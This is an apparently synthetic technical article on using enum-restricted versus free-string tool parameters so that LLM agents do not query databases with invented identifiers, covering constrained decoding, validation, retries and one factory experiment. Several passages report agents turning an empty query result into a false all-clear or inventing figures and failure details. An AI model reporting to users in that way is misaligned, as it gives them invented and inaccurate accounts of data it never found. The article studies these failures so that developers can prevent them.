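# Enum-constrained versus free-string tool parameters as a defence against agent hallucination in database queries

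## How an agent's database query goes wrong

Companies connect large language models to their databases so that people can ask questions in ordinary language, such as "How many defects did the bonding station have this week?" or "Where is my order?" The model usually works as an agent, which means it handles a task in several steps and calls other software to do so. It reaches the data through tools, which are functions that a developer has written. Each tool has parameters, which are named inputs such as a station code or an order status. The value the model supplies for a parameter is called an argument.

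A developer can let a parameter accept any text (a free string) or restrict it to a listed set of values (an enum, short for enumeration). With a free string, the model can supply a value that looks right but matches nothing in the database. Plausible output with no basis in fact is called hallucination, and in this case it is hard to notice because the database usually raises no error. An enforced enum keeps unlisted values out of the query, but the model can still pick the wrong value from the list.

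### From a question to rows

A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a function and supplies its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model the user's question and definitions of the available tools. The model returns a tool call. The application's code runs the function, here a database query, and sends the output back in a second request. The model then uses the output to write its answer or makes another call.

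The model doesn't run the tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it receives only the tool's schema and the returned result, not the code behind the tool. With a database tool, the model therefore has no access to the query or the table of stations that the query searches. It has to guess a station's code unless a developer has put the valid codes in the tool definition or the prompt, or an earlier call has returned them.

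Developers write tool definitions in JSON Schema, a standard format for declaring what a piece of structured data may contain. Here is a small tool for a factory with six stations, first with a free string:

```json
{
  "name": "get_station_performance",
  "description": "Defects and output for one station.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "station_id": { "type": "string" }
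    },
    "required": ["station_id"]
  }
}
```

And here is the same tool with an enum:

```json
{
  "name": "get_station_performance",
  "description": "Defects and output for one station.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "station_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["S1", "S2", "S3", "S4", "S5", "S6"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["station_id"]
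  }
}
```

Under the JSON Schema (2020) specification, a value passes the enum rule if it equals one of the elements in the list. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of the standard, requires two strings to match character for character, so "s4" fails where "S4" passes. The draft also forbids a rule from depending on anything except the schema and the input. The check therefore does not consult the database, and if the factory adds a seventh station, the list stays wrong until a person or a program updates it.

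Listing the allowed values in the tool definition does not enforce them. Either the model's provider must block unlisted values during generation (constrained decoding), or ordinary code must reject them before the query runs (validation before execution). Neither version of the tool above includes the fact that S4 is the bonding station, so a model that lacks this fact may still choose the wrong one of the six codes, even when the enum is enforced.

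### The station that did not exist

Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes what happens without the list. Chethan, who works at Siemens Digital Industries Software, had given the language model Qwen3-32B twelve analytics tools over the database of a simulated factory, all with free-string parameters. The request was for non-conformance trends at the bonding station (a non-conformance is a failure to meet specification, in effect a defect). The model needed a station code and wrote BOND-1. The tool's query then ran with this filter:

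```sql
WHERE station_id = 'BOND-1'
```

The factory has no station named BOND-1. Its bonding station is S4, the fourth of six on the line, so the filter matched nothing and the tool returned an empty result. The agent took this to mean that no failures had occurred and described the station's quality as excellent in its summary, but the station had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on the line that week.

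The agent made the mistake when it turned the user's question into a query, a step the user could not see. No component malfunctioned in the usual sense. The call was well formed, BOND-1 was a valid string, and the database correctly returned zero rows for a station of that name.

In Chethan's account, the agent reports no non-conformances but also cites excessive curing temperatures and presents a chart of failure modes, which is hard to reconcile. If both descriptions are accurate, the agent took the failure modes from somewhere other than the database, and the user received invented details as well as a false assurance that there were no non-conformances.

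### Why no rows is worse than an error

SQL, the query language for most such databases, returns an empty result rather than an error when a filter matches nothing, so the agent has no error message to react to and a developer has none to find in the log. In a later experiment by Chethan, in which the model fabricated 43% of its identifiers, 27 of the 31 fabricated codes produced empty results. The other four raised an SQL error because they broke a join (an operation that combines tables).

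*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) reports the same problem in commercial web APIs. On one people-search service, a query for the seniority level "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 records. The same query with "vice_president" returned no records and no error. An agent cannot tell from the response alone whether nobody matched the search or the server did not recognise the value.

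Li and colleagues then ran 192 complete agent loops, from the question to the final answer, to see what reaches the user. Of these, 94 ended on a tool response with zero rows. In 41% of the 94, the agent asserted that the thing in question did not exist, and in 28% it did so without any hedge. In 12% it invented a figure. One model received nothing from the tool and answered from its training that five to seven million engineers work at American companies. Most answers did carry some hedge, but a hedge leaves the user to work out whether to believe the answer, and the user knows less about the query than the agent does.

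The agents retried with a different value in 11 of the 94 cases and got no results in any of them. Models searching for people in information security changed "security" to "cybersecurity" or "infosec" and got zero results each time, because the value the vendor accepts is "it".

Some error messages also help an agent more than others. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a schema check that rejected a call before it reached the vendor named the offending parameter and listed its legal values, while a vendor's own server returned only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which left the agent to guess. The message must reach the model to be of use. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools, and its revision *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* addresses errors that reached only the application. It gives the example of the coding tool Cursor, which would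 send the same outdated date three times because the reason for the failure never reached the model. Chethan's remedy for BOND-1 meets both requirements, since a check rejects the call and returns the codes S1 to S6 to the agent, which resubmits with S4.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

Suppose again that the question concerns the bonding station, S4. The call can turn out in several ways besides the right one.

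| Outcome | Example | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The model leaves out station_id, or names it "station" | An error |
| Fabricated value | BOND-1 | Usually no rows |
| Wrong permitted value | S3, the riveting station | Real rows about the wrong station |
| Correct value, genuinely empty result | S4, in a week without defects | No rows, and this is the true answer |

An enforced enum prevents the agent from using a fabricated value, but not from choosing the wrong permitted value. The second error may be the hardest to notice, since the rows are real and the numbers plausible. Some queries correctly return nothing, so a developer cannot treat every empty result as a failure. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) does roughly that, putting an empty result from which the agent fails to recover in the same class as a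 syntax error. This is reasonable for test questions that all have answers, but on a live database it would also flag correct empty results, such as those for a week with no problems at the bonding station.

The best-developed classification of tool hallucination, in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), divides errors differently, into four types. In type hallucination, the model calls an irrelevant or non-existent tool, and in timing hallucination it needlessly repeats a call. Format hallucination covers broken structure, such as a missing parameter or a wrong parameter name, and so matches the malformed call. In content hallucination, the model makes up an argument. This sounds like the fabricated value, but Xu and colleagues have another model, GPT-4o, judge whether the value has a clear basis in the user's query, not whether it exists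 in the database.

A value can pass one test and fail the other. If a user mistypes an order number and the model copies it, the value has a basis in the user's query but matches nothing in the database. If a user names no station and the model fills in S3, the model has made up a value that exists. Whether BOND-1 fails the test that Xu and colleagues use is arguable, since the user did mention bonding. For a database tool, existence is the more practical test, because ordinary code can check it without a judge.

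Some schemes classify the same argument differently depending on the schema. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose tools change over time, counts a value that violates the schema as a syntax error and a value with no grounding in the context as a semantic error. BOND-1 is therefore a semantic error while station_id is a free string, but the same value becomes a syntax error once a developer declares the enum. A fall in semantic errors after such a change could be partly relabelling.

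Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, come closer to the distinction that matters for enums. In their example the user asks about Australia and the tool wants an abbreviated region code. "Australia" is a specification mismatch, and the call fails. "US" satisfies the specification and answers a different question, which they call task deviation. (Their category "hallucination name" concerns invented names of parameters, not invented values.)

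### Why models invent codes

BOND-1 is a sensible guess, and some other factory may well use it. The model's other invented codes in Chethan's experiment are similarly plausible, such as TABLET-PRESS-1 for a tablet compression station and CNC-BAY-A for computer-controlled machining. But this factory calls its bonding station S4, and general training can't supply that code because it is arbitrary and local. In Chethan's simulated pharmaceutical plant, S4 is the tablet compression station. A more capable model would still need the plant's own records to find the right code.

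Li and colleagues tested a service that listed no values for its language parameter and returned zero rows for full language names. Every model still wrote the correct code, such as "en", "es" or "fr", because the international two-letter language codes are common knowledge. General knowledge doesn't help with one vendor's private list of departments, which accepts "hr" and "communication" but returns nothing for "human_resources" or "communications".

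When a request lacks a required value, models also tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking the user, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures. The study behind this finding attributes the tendency to next-token prediction, the training task of continuing a text in a likely way. A required free-string parameter makes this easy, because the call must include some text in station_id and any text is accepted.

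Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that models handle natural-language names much better than cryptic identifiers. Replacing long random identifiers with meaningful names, or even with whole numbers counting up from zero, reduced hallucinations in retrieval tasks. This suggests a different fix for the factory, in which the model writes "bonding" and code translates it into S4.

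### Fixed queries and agents that write SQL

Chethan's tools use SQL queries that a developer wrote in advance, with a placeholder for the station code, so the model supplies only values. The drawback is that the agent can ask only questions the developer anticipated.

Other agents write the SQL themselves and pass it to a general tool, which typically has one free-string parameter for the whole query. These agents can also invent a value such as `'BOND-1'` inside the query. A JSON Schema check treats the whole query as one string, and the tool has no station_id parameter to which a developer could attach a list of permitted values. An enum of complete queries is possible, but it would again limit the agent to a set of fixed queries. An agent that writes its own SQL has to find out which values the database holds before it filters on them, for instance with a lookup tool that searches the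 database for a name and returns the matching identifiers.

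## Three ways to enforce a list of permitted values

An enum in a tool definition can act in three ways. It can be a hint that the model reads in its prompt but may not follow. The provider can also use it to constrain decoding, or the developer's code can validate the model's arguments against it before executing the call. The enum looks the same in the schema in all three cases, but only constrained decoding and validation guarantee that an executed call uses a permitted value.

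### The enum as a hint

A tool definition reaches the model as text. According to OpenAI's guide to function calling, the server inserts the definitions into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on. An enum therefore puts the codes S1 to S6 in the model's context before it writes one, which should make it much less likely to invent BOND-1. Without enforcement, the model follows the list only because training has made it likely to, and OpenAI calls this mode "best effort".

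Training can teach a model to match a schema most of the time. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that a new version of GPT-4o matched complicated schemas 93% of the time without enforcement, compared with less than 40% for a 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI considered 93% too low for dependable applications and added constrained decoding, which raised the score to 100%.

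Newer models do not always follow a schema better than older ones. The coding agent Pi has an editing tool that takes a list of replacements, each with the keys oldText and newText. In *Better Models* (July 2026), Armin Ronacher found that two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added extra keys, such as requireUnique, matchCase or oldText2. Pi rejected these calls because of the extra keys, although the text under the two real keys was correct to the byte in the calls Ronacher inspected. Older Anthropic models did not make this mistake.

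The fault appeared only in some longer sessions, after the model had read files and diagnosed a problem, and never on a fresh request to edit a file. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate, and turning on strict mode, the provider's setting for constrained decoding of tool arguments, eliminated the fault.

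Ronacher suspects that the malformed calls come from training. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts several names for the same parameter, repairs broken characters and silently drops unexpected keys. If Anthropic trains its models in a similar environment, a slightly malformed call still completes the task and earns the reward, so training does little to discourage such calls. This is a guess, since Anthropic does not publish its training environments.

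The evidence for enums is indirect, because the models invented keys and Ronacher did not test whether they would also invent values for an enum parameter. The OpenAI Codex models in the same tests did not invent keys. Still, a model upgrade made an unchanged tool's schema less effective as a hint, and a developer who tested only with short, fresh prompts would have missed the problem.

### From schema to token mask

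A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick. OpenAI describes the procedure in four steps.

1. The server converts the JSON Schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. For the factory tool, the rules allow an object with the single key station_id, whose value is one of the six codes.
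2. It processes the grammar into a form that it can consult quickly, and stores the result for later requests.
3. After every token, it works out from the grammar and the text so far which tokens may come next.
4. It masks all other tokens, which means it sets their probability to zero, and picks the next token from those that remain.

Suppose the model has written everything up to the opening quotation mark of the station code, and its most likely next token is BOND, the start of the invalid code BOND-1. No valid code begins with B, so the mask removes BOND, however probable it is, and leaves S. After S, only the digits 1 to 6 are valid, and after the digit, only the closing quotation mark.

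Some other implementations use finite-state machines, which are simpler than context-free grammars and can enforce any fixed list of codes. OpenAI chose the more powerful context-free grammars so that it could also support schemas that refer to themselves, such as one for a web page whose elements contain further elements.

The mask enforces only what the schema restricts. One of OpenAI's launch examples is a strict-mode tool for querying a table of orders. It has enums for the table, the columns to return and the comparison operators. In the filter conditions, however, the column name is a free string, and the comparison value can be any string or number. A model could therefore filter for a status of "fulfilled" in a database that records "shipped", the same error as BOND-1, and strict mode would let the call through.

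When an agent writes its own SQL, a grammar can restrict the values inside the query text, which an enum cannot do. OpenAI lets developers supply a grammar for a tool that takes plain text, and one of its examples is a timestamp whose month must be one of the twelve English names. A developer could in principle restrict the station codes in a query the same way. However, the grammar would have to cover all the SQL the agent may use, and OpenAI advises keeping grammars simple. It may reject a complex one, and a model working under a grammar that doesn't suit it can produce text that is valid but wrong, or far too long. The method is therefore better suited to a few fixed query shapes than to SQL in general.

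### How masking can distort the choice

After the mask has removed some tokens, the remaining probabilities add up to less than one, so the software rescales them. If p(t) is the probability that the model gives to token t after the text so far, a permitted token gets the new probability

```
q(t) = p(t) / Z,   where Z = the sum of p(u) over all permitted tokens u
```

and every other token gets zero. This preserves the ratios between permitted tokens at that step. It does not preserve the ratios between whole values.

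Suppose a parameter has two permitted values, "bond_prep" and "curing". The model's first token is "bond" with probability 0.7 or "cur" with probability 0.3. The next token is "_prep" with probability 0.02 if the first was "bond", and "ing" with probability 0.9 if it was "cur".

| Value | Model's own probability | Renormalised over whole values | Masked token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| bond_prep | 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 | 0.014 / 0.284 ≈ 5% | 0.7 × 1 = 70% |
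| curing | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.284 ≈ 95% | 0.3 × 1 = 30% |

Without any constraint, the model would write "bond_prep" 1.4% of the time, "curing" 27% of the time and something off the list the remaining 71.6% of the time. If we discarded everything off the list, about 95% of the remaining outputs would be "curing". With masking, the model instead writes "bond_prep" 70% of the time. Both "bond" and "cur" can begin a permitted value, so the mask changes nothing at the first step, and the model picks "bond" 70% of the time. After "bond", the only permitted continuation is "_prep", so the mask raises its probability from 0.02 to 1, and the model cannot go back to "cur".

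Masking divides a value's original probability by the product of the Z values at each step. For "bond_prep" this gives 0.014 / (1 × 0.02) = 0.7, and for "curing" it gives 0.27 / (1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The values that gain most are those the model was least likely to finish once it had started them. Lowering the temperature makes the software favour the most likely tokens more strongly, which worsens the problem here. At temperature zero the first token is always "bond", so the value is always "bond_prep".

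"Curing" may still be the wrong answer. After "bond", the model put 98% of its probability on continuations that lead to values not on the list, and much of that may have been for "bonding". If the user asked about bonding, "bond_prep" could be closer to the question than "curing", or perhaps neither value fits. Renormalising over whole values recovers the model's relative probabilities for the permitted values, which are only as good as what the model has learned about their meanings.

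The factory's codes, S1 to S6, don't have this problem because they differ in only one token, the digit. Both methods give the same probabilities as long as the closing quotation mark is about equally likely after each digit. The distortion occurs when values diverge at an early token and the tokens that follow have very different likelihoods, which is more typical of multi-word names such as order statuses or product categories.

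Park, Wang and colleagues studied this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). Their algorithm uses earlier samples to estimate how often each opening leads to a permitted output, and lowers the probability of openings that seldom do. Over many samples, its output approaches the model's own distribution over the permitted outputs. For a short enum, a simpler remedy is to compute the model's probability for each complete value and choose among those. Both remedies require control over the sampling, which a developer has with an open-weight model but usually not with a hosted one. OpenAI's description of its own method includes no such correction. A developer using a hosted model can still choose the enum's values, and "bonding" would be a better value than "bond_prep" if the model tends to write "bonding".

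### What OpenAI and Anthropic guarantee

OpenAI launched strict mode in August 2024. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta in November 2025, and the feature became generally available in February 2026. OpenAI tells developers in its current guide to structured outputs that they need not worry about the model "hallucinating an invalid enum value". Anthropic's *Strict tool use* likewise guarantees that a tool's input strictly follows the schema.

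Both companies make exceptions for refusals, truncated output and unsupported schema features. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, its response need not match the schema. If the output reaches its token limit, it may break off in the middle of the JSON. If a schema in strict mode uses an unsupported feature, the server returns an error. These cases are unlikely to put a fabricated value into a query, because code can detect all three. OpenAI reports a refusal in a separate field, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the stop reason for refusals and truncation.

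Other gaps produce no error, and the first comes from OpenAI's defaults. In Chat Completions, the older interface, strict mode is off unless the developer turns it on. In Responses, the newer one, a developer who leaves the setting out gets strict mode if the server can convert the schema to its requirements, and best effort otherwise. In that case, the tool appears in the response with strict set to false. The enum version of the factory tool shown earlier does not set strict, so its list would be only a hint in Chat Completions.

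The second gap affects fine-tuned OpenAI models, which a customer has trained further on its own data. When such a model makes several function calls in one turn, OpenAI disables strict mode for those calls. This exception has narrowed since 2024, when OpenAI advised anyone using strict mode to turn off parallel calls.

The gap in Anthropic's enforcement is that the model may return a listed value with different capitalization, most often in the first letter of a word after a space. In Anthropic's example, the list contains "Conversation topic 3" and the model returns "Conversation Topic 3". The response finishes normally, with no error or special stop reason. This can also happen in strict tool use, which contradicts Anthropic's other page, where "No need to validate and retry tool calls" is listed as a benefit of strict mode.

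The difference in capitalization matters because many databases are case-sensitive when they compare text. If the table stores "Out for delivery" and the model writes "Out For Delivery", the query can return no rows and no error, as happened with BOND-1. Codes such as S4, which contain no spaces, are less exposed to this problem. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing values and avoiding lists in which two values differ only by case. Even a developer who uses strict mode therefore needs a small piece of validation code that looks up the stored spelling before the query runs.

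Strict mode also shapes the schema. OpenAI requires every parameter to be mandatory, and warns that the model will try to fill in the schema even when the user's input has nothing to do with it. If a user names no station, a mandatory enum leaves the model no choice but to pick one. OpenAI's workaround is to let the parameter also be null (empty). Under the JSON Schema rule that a value must equal an element of the list, null then has to be in the enum too:

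```json
"station_id": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "enum": ["S1", "S2", "S3", "S4", "S5", "S6", null]
}
```

OpenAI's examples leave null out of the list of permitted values, so a standard validator run afterwards would reject the null that the examples are meant to allow.

Anthropic allows up to 20 strict tools per request and, across all their schemas, up to 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that can take more than one type, including those that can be a string or null. Chethan's twelve factory tools would fit within these limits, but an agent with dozens of tools might not. Anthropic suggests reserving strict mode for tools where a violation would do real harm. Ronacher suspects that these limits are why Claude Code does not use strict mode. OpenAI limits the number of enum values in a schema, which affects the choice of parameters to enumerate.

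Listing database values in an enum also sends them to the model provider. Anthropic stores the compiled schema for up to 24 hours after its last use, separately from the messages and without the same protection for health data, so it forbids protected health information in enum values. A hospital could list ward codes in an enum, but not patients' names.

### Checking the value before the query runs

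Validation before execution needs nothing from the provider. The model writes whatever it likes, and the developer's code checks it. In the design by Chethan, the operation that does this is called resolve. It takes the model's value and returns either a match or an error that carries the valid set. A minimal version for the factory could look like this:

```python
STATIONS = {"S1": "CNC milling", "S2": "Drilling", "S3": "Riveting",
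            "S4": "Bonding", "S5": "Non-destructive testing",
            "S6": "Final assembly"}

def resolve(value):
    if value in STATIONS:
        return {"match": value}
    return {"error": f"No station called {value!r}", "valid": STATIONS}
```

The agent sends this error back to the model, as in Chethan's remedy for BOND-1, but here the message includes the station names. The names show that S4 is the bonding station, so the model does not have to guess among six bare codes.

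The check can also use a more current list than a schema does. In this sketch the list is part of the code, but `resolve` could read it from the database's table of stations, so that a seventh station would be valid as soon as someone entered it. Chethan uses a configuration file for each plant, with 45 required entries that define things such as its stations, failure codes and products. The system won't start if an entry is missing. The tools take their permitted values from this file, so a developer doesn't have to type the list again.

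Resolve is one of three operations in what Chethan calls an interface contract, along with contextualize and annotate. Along with its code, each permitted value carries context that shapes the query, such as the station's failure codes, the applicable regulations and the stations before and after it. A layer around the tools validates the call before execution and structures the result afterwards.

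The contract also requires each session to use a single version of the station list and forbids changes to existing versions. It has these rules because Chethan had observed, on another platform, that two agents could work with different versions of the list at the same time, so the same code might mean different things to each. As a result, a session can't use a station added after the session began.

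A retry loop needs a limit because a model can keep sending wrong values. Chethan's contract includes circuit-breaking, which stops the agent mid-run when it reaches a cap on tool-call rounds. If the cap is three rounds and the model sends BOND-1, then BONDING and then STATION-BOND, the agent stops and can report that it could not identify the station, which is much better than reporting excellent quality for a station it has not identified.

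The benchmark in *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets such a cap in three ways. The first limits rounds of interaction and ends the task when the model exceeds the limit. The second limits the total number of tool calls and ignores any further ones. The third limits calls to one particular tool and makes only that tool unavailable. For a database agent, the third is often the most useful, since the model can still ask the user or try a lookup tool after it has used up its attempts at the query. Whichever limit the developer chooses, the check protects the query only if it interprets the call exactly as the tool does, which becomes important when the input is hostile.

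### How well checking and retrying work

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model tries out its tool calls in a simulation before making the real ones. The system's first component is a validator with two parts. Fixed rules check whatever the schema states formally, including enum values, types and required parameters. A helper model checks requirements that are clear only from the description or the task. For example, if a free-string parameter is described as a stock ticker, "Apple Inc." satisfies the schema but should be "AAPL".

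On a set of simple calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard collection of tool-calling tests, the validator caught 100% of the errors against the schema. It caught 71% of the other errors with GPT-4o as the helper, 69% with GPT-4.1-nano and 63% with the small model Qwen-2.5-7B. It did not reject any correct arguments. With such a validator, the helper model has to check a described string, whose valid values appear only in its description. Moving those values into an enum lets the schema check catch unlisted values instead, and that check missed no errors in this test. The 63% to 71% figures also cover other mistakes, such as values that do not fit the user's task, so the rate for unlisted values alone could be higher or lower.

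Catching errors is useful only if more tasks then succeed, and validation accounted for a small part of the improvement when Gecko was tested with GPT-4o. On tasks with several turns, GPT-4o reached 61.0% accuracy without Gecko and 72.0% with it. Accuracy fell to 70.5% when Zhang and colleagues removed validation, and to 61.5% when they removed the component that judges whether the task is complete. Validation may have added little because GPT-4o seldom broke the schema.

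Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of retries on simple tasks with GPT-4o. The success rate rose from 92.25% with no retries to 96.50% with up to three, and most of the gain came from the first retry. The average time per task more than doubled, from 7.54 to 18.11 seconds, as did the average cost, from $0.00987 to $0.02557. The time and cost figures include the simulated tool responses and the model that judges them. Checking a value against a list costs much less, because code does the checking and a second model call is needed only after a rejection.

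Gecko also has a weakness with databases, because its simulation has no record of which rows exist. Zhang and colleagues point out that its answers can differ from the real ones when a tool depends on a hidden database. In their tests on airline and retail tasks, they therefore ran read-only queries against the real databases and simulated only the calls that change data. A validator for station codes has to check against the real list for the same reason.

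*Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with a method for agents that have many tools. The method divides the tools into groups, asks the model for a call from each group, discards the calls that fail a check, and then asks the model again with only the tools whose calls passed. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B and 20 tools, it raised accuracy from 53.54% to 64.77%. Without the check, it lowered accuracy slightly, to 52.24%.

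That result is weak evidence about enums, however, because the check covers only the function name, parameter names and value types. BOND-1 is a string, so it would pass. The model also receives no error message, so its second attempt benefits from a shorter list of tools rather than an explanation of what went wrong. The check may matter more here than in Gecko because it determines which tools the model sees, and because the model is much weaker.

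Ye and colleagues report the most discouraging results. Their 200 tasks combine an average of seven kinds of constraint each. Code checks every step and returns detailed feedback after a violation. None of the nine models completed more than 20% of the tasks when it had to respect all the constraints. The models broke constraints in over half the cases and had limited ability to correct themselves even after feedback.

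The models in *CCTU* had trouble mainly with limits on resources, such as the number of calls, and with rules for the form of the final answer. A wrong station code is easier to correct, because the model only has to choose one of the six values listed in the error message. The *CCTU* results do apply to a cap on rounds, which a developer should not rely on the model to keep. The code that runs the agent should enforce the cap.

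### Comparing the three

| | Guarantee | Delay | Cost | Dependence on the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | None | None | Tokens for the list in the prompt | Little, but compliance can change with each model version |
| Constrained decoding | No unlisted value, apart from the exceptions above | A wait when the schema is new, little afterwards | Tokens for the list, no second call | High with a hosted model |
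| Validation before execution | No unlisted value reaches the database, if every query passes through the check | Almost none for a valid value, one more model call for a rejected one | An extra model call per rejection | None |

Compiling the grammar for a new schema causes a delay. In 2024 OpenAI put it at under ten seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one, and its current function-calling guide mentions the delay only for fine-tuned models. Anthropic stops trying to compile a schema after 180 seconds. It keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but has to recompile if the schema's structure changes, though not if only a name or description does. The delay hardly matters for an enum that changes once a year, but an application that rebuilds the enum from the database at every request could face it each time the values differ.

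A developer who runs an open-weights model, such as the Qwen3-32B that Chethan used, can constrain its decoding with open-source software such as Outlines, without depending on a provider. With a hosted model, the provider decides which schema features work, how many strict tools a request may contain and what the defaults are. A developer who moves an agent between OpenAI and Anthropic may have to rewrite the schema, since OpenAI requires every parameter to be marked as required and recommends null types for optional ones, while Anthropic limits those types.

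Anthropic's helper libraries combine all three methods in a small way. Anthropic's constrained decoding does not support numeric minimums, so if a schema requires a value of at least 100, most of the libraries remove the rule, add it to the parameter's description as a hint, and send a schema that requires only a whole number. Those that validate responses then check the minimum in code.

The same combination suits a list of stations: an enum in the schema, strict mode where the provider offers it, and a check in code before the query. The check catches changes in capitalization, and it catches invalid values if the enum is silently treated as a hint. It can't make up for an outdated enum under strict mode. If the schema stops at S6, the model can't write S7, so S7 never reaches the check. The schema and the check should therefore take their lists from the same source.

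Strict mode also makes gaps in the model's information harder to detect than validation alone does. When validation rejects BOND-1, the log records the attempt, and the developer can see that the model doesn't have the code for the bonding station. Under constrained decoding, the same model writes one of the six permitted codes, and the developer can't tell from the log whether it was a guess.

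## The factory-database experiment: free strings against enums

Chethan tested the two designs on the same 72 database questions. The model fabricated a value in 31 of the 72 calls (43%) with free strings and in none with enums. An enforced list makes fabricated values impossible, so the new information is the 43%. That figure is uncertain because Chethan's descriptions of the failed calls are consistent with anything from 43% to 81%, and because the model in the free-string arm never saw the valid codes.

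*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, May 2026) first reported the experiment. A companion paper, *Template-as-Ontology* (Chethan, 2026), describes it in more detail, and the two accounts differ on several points.

### How the experiment worked

A program simulated 30 days of work at six sites, one each in aerospace, pharmaceuticals, cars, electronics, drinks and warehousing. It wrote about 15,000 to 18,000 database rows per site. The drinks plant had 14 stations and each of the others had six. An agent running Qwen3-32B could query each database through the same twelve tools, which covered production, quality, materials, engineering changes and equipment.

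Chethan wrote twelve questions, one per tool, and adapted them to each industry. Most describe things in words, as an engineer would, so the agent has to find the matching code. For "Break down OEE for the drilling station", which is about equipment effectiveness, the agent must supply S2. For a question about the supplier Alcoa, it must supply SUP-AL-ALCOA-01. Chethan describes these as everyday questions and included no deliberately ambiguous ones.

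Chethan ran each question once with enums in the tool definitions and once with free strings, both times at temperature 0.

| | Fabricated value | Empty result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enum | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Free string | 31 (43%) | 27 (38%) | 14 (19%) |

### What the model invented

The fabrications occurred at every site, from 4 of 12 calls in warehousing (33%) to 6 of 12 in pharmaceuticals and drinks (50%). Twelve calls are too few to rank the industries, as the 95% confidence interval for warehousing runs from 12% to 62%.

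| Tool type | Calls | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 18 | 8 (44%) |
| Quality | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| Materials | 12 | 6 (50%) |
| Engineering change | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| Operations | 12 | 5 (42%) |

Chethan suggests that quality and materials tools did worst because their failure codes and supplier codes are more specialised. The data hardly support this, since quality and production differ by a single call. The low figure for engineering changes has a simpler explanation, which is that neither of the two questions on that subject in the aerospace set, which Chethan prints in full, needs an identifier.

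Chethan sorts the 31 fabricated values into three kinds:

- 18 were plausible synonyms, such as "CNC-Machining" for S1 or "Bonding-Station" for S4.
- 9 were generic factory identifiers, such as "Line-1" or "Cell-3".
- 4 were invented codes in a realistic format, such as "BOND-VOID-002" where the real code is BND-VOID-001.

The three kinds need different repairs. A model that writes "Bonding-Station" has identified the right station but not its code, so a lookup tool could translate its answer into S4. "Line-1" doesn't indicate which station the user meant, so a program could only reject it. The invented failure codes are riskier to repair automatically, because a program that silently replaced BOND-VOID-002 with the most similar real code could easily choose a different defect from the one the user asked about.

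### What else the enum changed

In the free-string arm, the model saw the parameters' names, types and descriptions, but neither the tool definitions nor the system prompt listed the valid identifiers. The model had to supply a code it had no way of knowing. The enum both gave it the codes and restricted it to them, so the difference between the arms combines the effects of the information and the restriction.

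This experiment can't show how much an enum's restriction adds once the model can see the list of valid codes. That is the useful question for a developer who can write an enum, because they already have the list and could paste it into the parameter's description. Chethan defends the free-string arm as realistic because many agents have tool definitions but no local vocabulary, which is a fair description of careless deployments.

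*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of whether models decline to call a tool when none fits, shows how to isolate the effect of restricting the answer. All three conditions use the same prompt. Two require a one-line answer and differ only in that one applies a grammar limiting the answer to ten tool names or "None". Any difference between their answers therefore comes from the grammar. The third condition gives the model room to explain, so the study can separately measure how much the one-line limit hurts performance.

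Chethan's enum arm may have included a third component, semantic context. According to the May paper, the enum came "with semantic context attached", such as each station's failure codes. But according to the companion paper, the arms differed only in the parameter schema, which was a list of codes in the enum arm and a plain string in the other.

The results suggest that the model had more information than the bare codes. Six of the twelve aerospace questions require a station code. Chethan reports that the other industries follow the same pattern, which would make 36 calls. Nothing in the list S1 to S6 identifies S4 as the bonding station. A model guessing among six codes would get about 6 of the 36 right. It could do better by assuming that the codes follow the usual order of production, but getting all 36 right that way is not plausible.

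So either the model could see the station names, or "correct" has a weaker meaning, such as a valid code that returned some rows. Neither paper defines the term. If the weaker meaning applies, the 72 correct calls could include some that used a permitted but wrong value, since the results have no separate column for those.

Chethan acknowledges in the May paper that the design does not separate the effect of the list from that of the context, and that an ordinary enum alone would probably remove most of the fabrications. He judged the benefit of the context informally, by comparing answers with the known data.

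### Where the zero comes from

The papers give three explanations for the absence of fabricated values, one for each way an enum can act. The companion paper says the schema makes it impossible for the model to write an unlisted value, which would require constrained decoding. The same passage says that Fuse, the Siemens platform that ran the agent, checks enum values before forwarding a call. The May paper credits a validation gate, but also predicts no fabricated values for any model that "respects enum constraints", which describes the enum as a hint that the model follows.

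If the check alone produced the zero, the model could have written BOND-1 many times without any of those calls reaching the database. Chethan does not report how many calls the check rejected, which would show how well Qwen3-32B followed the list by itself.

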